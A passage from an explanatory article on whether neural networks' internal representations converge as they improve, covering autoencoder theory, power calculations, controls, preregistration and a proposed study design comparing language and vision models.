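These results also cover only networks of the same kind trained on the same data, whose representations already differ little. The representations of a vision model and a language model might keep converging for much longer. Comparing checkpoints saved during their training would show whether they do.

### Equal performance, different training

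The cleanest way to test whether performance determines similarity is to hold performance fixed and change how the networks learn. Shi and colleagues did this with *linear autoencoders*, which turn an input x into a representation Ex and reconstruct the input as WEx. Many different representations give equally good output, as with the two-layer networks described earlier.

They prove that when training moves in very small steps, with no penalty on large weights, EEᵀ − WᵀW never changes, so any imbalance between the two halves at the random start remains at the end of training.

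For example, suppose the representation has two directions, with encoder strength e and decoder strength w in each. Perfect reconstruction requires ew = 1, while training keeps e² − w² fixed. If run A starts with e² − w² equal to 1.5 in the first direction and 0 in the second, its e² values end at 2 and 1. Run B starts with the two directions swapped, so its e² values end at 1 and 2. Both runs reconstruct every input perfectly. But if the inputs vary equally and independently in the two directions, linear CKA between the runs is only 0.8, and more data won't raise it. Weight decay removes the difference because it pushes e and w towards equal values.

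The experiments on these autoencoders agreed with the theory. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs met strict criteria for matching neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size, and none of 500 pairs did in the limit of unlimited data. With weight decay, pairs matched reliably once each run had at least 4,096 examples. Starting with very small weights or forcing the decoder to mirror the encoder had the same effect.

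When trained on 250,000 small images, nonlinear networks agreed on which images were neighbours in all 96 pairs, although Shi and colleagues had predicted that separate runs wouldn't reliably agree without weight decay. Leftover imbalance still made distances differ slightly more between runs, and weight decay removed this effect, so the mechanism seems to exist in these networks but to be too weak to change the neighbours. The comparison used nine coordinates close to the output, where networks that have learned the same task are perhaps most likely to agree.

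When the objectives differed, the theory erred in the other direction, predicting more agreement than real networks showed. In computed solutions for the idealised case with two contrastive objectives, described earlier, 94 of 96 pairs ordered the distances among eight test inputs identically, as the theory predicts, but this required about 17 billion training examples. The real networks trained with the two objectives had only 500,000 images to learn from, and they disagreed even about neighbours. If these networks differed only in the way the theory describes, an increasing curve relating one network's distances to the other's would explain all the variation that a straight line leaves unexplained. The best curve typically explained only 15% of it.

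## How should a test of convergence be designed?

Comparing public language and vision models can show that similarity and benchmark scores rise together, but not why. Training small networks from scratch can separate the causes, though small networks may not behave like large ones. The design below therefore has an arm for each method. Before starting either arm, researchers make every choice that could otherwise bias the result.

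### The hypothesis and the number to estimate

The claim that networks converge as they improve is too vague for any result to refute. A testable version is that, among pre-trained language models from different developers, those with higher scores on a text benchmark about how things look also have higher neighbour overlap with a fixed panel of vision models, measured on photographs and captions that were not in any of the models' training data.

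The vision models might be DINOv3, MAE (which learned by filling in hidden patches of images) and one model trained on labels. None of these learned from captions, so caption training can't explain a match with a language model. The language models should have had no post-training, because post-training can raise a benchmark score without changing how a model represents captions.

The test uses one model from each family, whichever is closest to 8 billion connection weights. This keeps size roughly constant, so wider layers alone can't explain a trend. But it also narrows the range of scores, which makes a real trend harder to see.

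The quantity to estimate is the slope β in

$$s_j=\alpha+\beta x_j+\varepsilon_j$$

where x_j is the benchmark score of family j's model, s_j is its calibrated similarity averaged over the vision panel, and ε_j is whatever the score doesn't explain. A correlation alone would be a poor target, since it can be close to 1 when similarity has barely moved.

Researchers also need to state the smallest slope that would matter. Herbst and colleagues found overlaps a little above 0.3 between vision and text-embedding models on good captions, compared with about 0.5 within a modality. If the families' scores span 30 points, a slope of 0.002 per point raises similarity by 0.06 over that range, a bit under a third of the gap between those two figures. A much smaller increase would be hard to call convergence, so 0.002 is a reasonable minimum.

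### New photographs with detailed captions

The evaluation set should be 10,000 photographs taken after the newest model finished training, each with a description of several sentences written by a person. At five minutes per description, the writing would take about 830 hours.

Using new photographs avoids having to search a model's training data for the test images, which is usually impossible. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes models with downloadable weights from those whose developers also release the training data and code, and lists Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and Marin in the second group. For most other models, outsiders can't check what the training data contained. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires.

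New photographs guarantee only that the exact pairs are new. A new picture of the Eiffel Tower is still familiar to a model trained on thousands of others, so ordinary objects and places are a better choice than landmarks.

Near-duplicates would inflate the scores, so the dataset should contain only one photograph per scene, and an automatic filter should remove any remaining near-duplicates. The filter shouldn't use a model from the vision panel. If it used DINOv3, for example, it would remove some of DINOv3's own nearest neighbours and change that model's scores for reasons unrelated to convergence.

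### Measures, layers and yardsticks

With 10,000 inputs, neighbour overlap at k = 10, 100 and 1,000 compares the 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the set closest to each input. The smallest k is 10 because Shi and colleagues found that scores for k = 1 differed by up to 19% from those for k = 10 when k was the same fraction of the set in both cases. Debiased CKA compares the overall arrangement of the inputs and has a chance level of zero for every layer.

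The main measure is overlap at 1%, the level of detail at which earlier studies found a trend. The other three measures are secondary, and *Holm's correction* adjusts for testing all three. The smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05, and testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold.

Every comparison uses the same relative depth in each network. When Herbst and colleagues compared all the layers of one pair of models, similarity peaked roughly 85% of the way through both, so that depth is a sensible choice. Fixing the layer beforehand also avoids having to calibrate a maximum over layers. Preprocessing can reverse a trend, as it did for the BLOOMZ models, so a slope should count as support only if it has the same sign with and without cutting off extreme values.

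Shuffling the pairings gives the level of similarity expected by chance, and untrained copies of each network show how much similarity comes from architecture alone. The researchers set the same-modality ceiling by comparing the vision models with one another and the language models with one another, using only pairs from different developers.

### A benchmark that should not track similarity

Herbst and colleagues suggested that similarity correlates with knowledge about the world but not with arithmetic skill. They proposed this after seeing their results, so it needs a new test, with one benchmark about how things look and one about arithmetic. The arithmetic benchmark is the *negative control*, because the proposed explanation gives no reason to expect similarity to correlate with it. If similarity correlates equally well with both benchmarks, general progress in training is enough to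 explain the result.

That test is hard because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Suppose similarity correlates at 0.70 with the visual benchmark, which in turn correlates at 0.80 with the arithmetic benchmark. Similarity would then correlate at 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 with arithmetic, even if the two had no separate connection. Distinguishing 0.70 from 0.56 with 80% power would take about 92 independent model families, by a standard approximation for comparing two correlations in the same sample.

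The researchers could reduce the number of families needed by including more models that are strong at mathematics but weak on visual knowledge, or the reverse. If this lowered the correlation between benchmarks to 0.40, the expected arithmetic correlation would fall to 0.28, and the test would need about 38 families. That is still a lot, so among public models the negative control can reveal only a glaring problem.

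### How many families are enough?

*Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size if it exists. For a correlation r, a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2+3$$

independent observations. For r = 0.5, artanh(r) is 0.549, which gives n ≈ 29. Since models from one family are not independent, that means 29 families.

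Existing studies fall far short of this. Herbst and colleagues studied 21 language models from six families, and Shi and colleagues tested four families. Lambert's lecture names at least 13 families with public weights, and the studies of convergence add BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and Gemma, which makes 16. The usable number is lower, because some families have no small version without post-training, and some developers may have trained on the output of others' models.

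| Independent families | Chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 | Correlation detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 0.99 |
| 6 | 16% | 0.92 |
| 16 | 51% | 0.65 |
| 29 | 80% | 0.50 |

The formula is rough for the smallest numbers, but it still shows that a test with six families would usually miss a correlation of 0.5. Adding vision models or photographs makes each measurement more precise without adding any language-model families.

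A study with 16 families could still be worth running, because the smallest slope of interest may correspond to a stronger correlation. If the families' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and similarity has a standard deviation of 0.02 around the regression line, a slope of 0.002 per point implies a correlation of 0.71. A study with 16 families would detect a correlation that strong almost 90% of the time. But nobody knows the scatter around the line in advance, and if it were 0.04, the correlation would be only 0.45.

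A non-significant result is weak evidence of no trend. If 16 families gave a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% interval would still run from about −0.5 to 0.5. The decision rule should therefore use the 95% interval for the slope:

- If the whole interval is above zero, similarity rises with the score. Whether it rises enough to matter depends on where the interval lies relative to 0.002.
- If the whole interval is below 0.002, the result counts against convergence of the stated size, whether or not the slope is zero.
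- If the interval includes both zero and 0.002, the test is undecided.

### Predicting models that don't exist yet

Koepke and colleagues fitted a line relating benchmark score to representational similarity in older models, and on most benchmarks it didn't predict the similarity of newer ones. They counted a model as new if it beat the strongest model tested by Huh and colleagues on at least one benchmark. Selecting on scores is a little risky, because some models qualify through a lucky or unusual result on one benchmark, and these tend to have less similarity than their score would predict. Selecting by release date avoids this problem.

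The best version of the test is to publish the fitted line now and apply it to model families released over the following year, since nobody can adjust the analysis to fit models that don't exist yet. This would also help show whether similarity is still rising with benchmark score or has plateaued. Suppose the best current models score 70 and have a similarity of 0.30, and five new families score 85 on average. Their average similarity should be 0.33 if the trend continues with a slope of 0.002 per point, or 0.30 if similarity has plateaued. If the scatter between families is 0.02, the average of five has a standard error of about 0.009, so the two predictions are more than three standard errors apart. Uncertainty in the fitted line would narrow this margin, but a handful of new families could still be enough to distinguish a rise from a plateau, provided that the benchmark has enough headroom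 for them to score well above the old range.

### Recording the rules beforehand

Shi and colleagues call an experiment *preregistered* if they fixed and recorded its predictions, settings and decision rules before running it. Preregistration matters a great deal in this field because there are so many measures and ways to prepare the vectors. They list every preregistered prediction with its outcome, including a fair number that failed.

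Their experience also shows how preregistered tests can go wrong. One rule classified the overlap between spanning trees as mostly nearest-neighbour overlap, but two of its conditions are met almost automatically, so passing it meant little. Another rule was supposed to detect overlap that rises as the evaluation set grows, but its result was "no change" on artificial data with that property. A third test needed a method of estimating how two models' distances are related. Every candidate method failed a check on artificial data, so they didn't run the test and reported the remaining results as plain measurements.

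A trial run on artificial data with a known answer can reveal all these problems before anyone looks at real data, so the design should include one. A *positive control* checks a single step in a similar way. Shi and colleagues found that an increasing curve explained little of the difference between two kinds of trained network. They also applied the procedure to a case where such a curve explained all of the difference, and it recovered 100%, so the low figure for the real networks wasn't due to a fault in the procedure.

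### Can the analysis recover a known answer?

A well-powered test can still give the wrong answer if its measure is too flexible. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) demonstrated this with 20 vision models and about 4.5 million human judgements. In each judgement, a person saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. A common way to compare models with people is to fit a linear map to each model's vectors to predict these judgements as well as possible, then call the model that predicts them best the most human-like.

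To check this method, Avitan and Golan used a procedure called *model recovery*:

1. Fit a linear map for each of the 20 models to the human judgements.
2. Pick one fitted model as the truth, and let it generate artificial judgements with about as much inconsistency as people show.
3. Fit all 20 models to the artificial judgements from scratch.
4. Check whether the model that generated the judgements predicts new ones best.

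With 100,000 judgements, the model that had generated them won less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million, it won less than 80% of the time. The mistakes were systematic, with one version of CLIP often winning on judgements that another model had generated. Limiting every model to 500 principal components gave all the maps the same number of adjustable values but didn't help. Less flexible maps made the models easier to tell apart but predicted human judgements less well.

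The 80% figure comes from this set of models and this task, but the same risk arises whenever researchers fit a map between two networks, as in stitching or linear prediction, because the map can remove the differences they want to measure. The main measures in this design therefore don't use a fitted map. A linear map can still be a secondary measure, since two networks might arrange the same information differently.

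Model recovery also provides the rehearsal. The researchers can make artificial "language models" by mixing a real vision model's vectors with noise, and then run the complete analysis on three made-up worlds:

| Artificial world | What the analysis should report |
|---|---|
| The share of vision content is unrelated to the benchmark score | a slope in no more than 5% of runs |
| The share rises with the score, giving a true slope of 0.002 | a slope in at least 80% of runs |
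| The share is constant, but the noise spreads over more dimensions as the score rises | a slope in no more than 5% of runs |

The third world imitates how wider layers can inflate CKA. If the analysis fails on any of the three, the researchers should change it before looking at the real scores.

Avitan and Golan also suggest choosing inputs on which the candidate models disagree. Here, researchers could photograph the same object in several settings and several objects in the same setting. Networks that differ in how much weight they give to objects and settings would disagree most about these pictures. The researchers would have to fix the proportion of such pictures beforehand, because adding more would probably lower the scores.

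### Training small networks from scratch

The experimental arm trains small vision networks on photographs and small language models on captions. Each one must then identify the main object, from the picture or from the caption, through a linear probe. Because the categories are the same for both, the researchers can match a vision network and a language model on accuracy. Three things vary separately:

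- *Seed*: two networks differ only in their random starting point.
- *Data*: the captions describe the photographs that the vision network saw, or a separate collection.
- *Objective*: the vision network learns from labels or by filling in missing patches, and the language model predicts the next word or a hidden one.

Width stays fixed in these comparisons because it can affect similarity by itself. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) reports that, in experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations across training runs. Networks with only two units in the compared layer could differ a lot between runs. Two such networks, trained on the same small photographs, had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses.

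*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) provides a useful template for matching networks on performance. Mutlu trained 20 pairs of small image networks, and the two networks in each pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits, in the same sequence. Mutlu counted a pair as matched at the first checkpoint where both networks were at least 97% accurate and within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

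Sixteen pairs met this rule. Their average CKA over two layers was still only about 0.86, although the networks in each pair had the same starting weights and the same final training data. In a separate run of five pairs, extending the shared training fivefold didn't remove the difference between their representations. Linear probes trained on 500 examples per digit performed almost equally well on both networks' representations. Mutlu showed this with an *equivalence test*, which checks whether the difference in performance is reliably smaller than a margin fixed in advance (here half a percentage point).

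The template needs a baseline of network pairs trained in the same order but with different seeds, because a CKA of 0.86 is hard to interpret without knowing what such pairs would score. Dropping unmatched pairs can also bias the result, so it helps that Mutlu also reports all 20 pairs at a common endpoint, where CKA was about 0.85.

Networks matched on total accuracy can also behave less alike than the term "behavioral convergence" implies. At that endpoint, the two groups of networks were wrong on about 1.4% and 1.5% of the images on average, and the networks in a pair gave different answers on 2.7%. The maximum possible with those error rates is 2.9%, so the paired networks shared very few mistakes. Their representations may have differed partly because the networks were computing different functions. A better rule would also match networks on their answers to individual items.

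Five pairs per condition are too few. In one comparison, Mutlu replaced ReLU units with a version that lets a small part of each negative value through, and the difference between the networks shrank in all five pairs. A rank-based test gave a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with five pairs. Shi and colleagues used a stricter standard, calling agreement reliable only if they could be 95% confident that more than 90% of pairs would agree. Meeting that standard takes at least 29 pairs, even if all of them agree. Each network can belong to only one pair, so 29 pairs require 58 training runs per condition, which is practical only for small networks.

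To test whether performance itself affects how similar networks' representations are, researchers should raise performance in different ways. They could raise networks from 60% to 70% accuracy by training for longer, by adding data or by adding width. If similarity depends on performance, it should rise by about the same amount each time. If it rises only when the networks are trained on more of the same data, shared data is the better explanation.

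### What each pattern would mean

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Performance and similarity both rise, new families fit the line, and every way of raising performance in small networks also raises similarity | convergence driven by capability |
| Both rise, but similarity follows arithmetic just as closely | general progress, such as more or better data, with no special role for shared content |
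| Both rise among public models, but not in small networks matched for data | shared data or lineage, or an effect that appears only in large models |
| Performance rises, similarity flat | no convergence over this range, if the slope's interval is below 0.002 |
| Similarity rises, performance flat | shared data, architecture or failures; capability isn't the cause |
| Similarity rises at 10% and 1%, but not at 0.1% | convergence on broad groupings only |
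| Older families fit a rising line, newer ones fall below it | a plateau |
| The raw score rises, the calibrated score doesn't | an artefact of chance similarity |
| Neither rises | nothing, because the models are too alike in performance to test the trend |

Koepke and colleagues found roughly that recent language models improved on reasoning benchmarks while their similarity to vision models stayed flat. This would count strongly against the hypothesis only if similarity had room to rise. Poor captions or a weak set of vision models could hold it down. Comparing the language models with one another helps to separate these explanations. If their similarity to each other is also flat and already near its maximum, they may have learned everything that the captions can reveal. If it is still rising, their representations are becoming more similar to each other but not to those of vision models.

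If similarity rises while performance stays flat, the result undermines the claim that capability drives convergence. Networks can be similar because they fail in the same way. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that language models' representations were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Researchers who measured only similarity would have taken this as good evidence of convergence.

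Mixed results are likely, so the researchers should decide beforehand how to treat them. The fairest rule is probably to claim support for the trend only if the main measure shows it and the prediction for new families holds, and to use the experimental arm to determine its cause.

### The strongest models are out of reach

This test needs the vectors inside each model. Outsiders can get them for models with public weights, but not for models such as Claude and GPT, which companies offer only as a service.

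The lag this creates for outsiders depends on the measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones in general capability by an average of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag in hacking and other cyber tasks at six to seven months.

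A few months' delay wouldn't matter much if similarity rose smoothly, since outsiders could test each generation a little late. Computing power is another limit. Herbst and colleagues could run all their experiments on a single graphics processor, but the largest open models need more than one.

Companies could take part without releasing weights. Because the evaluation set is fixed, a company could run its model on the 10,000 captions and publish only the ID numbers of each caption's 1,000 nearest neighbours, in order. This list of 10 million numbers would be small enough to email when compressed, and would reveal little about how the model works. Outsiders could use it to compute the chance level and the neighbour overlap at all three levels of detail. They couldn't calculate CKA, which needs the similarity values, and they would have to trust that the company used the agreed layer and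 preprocessing.
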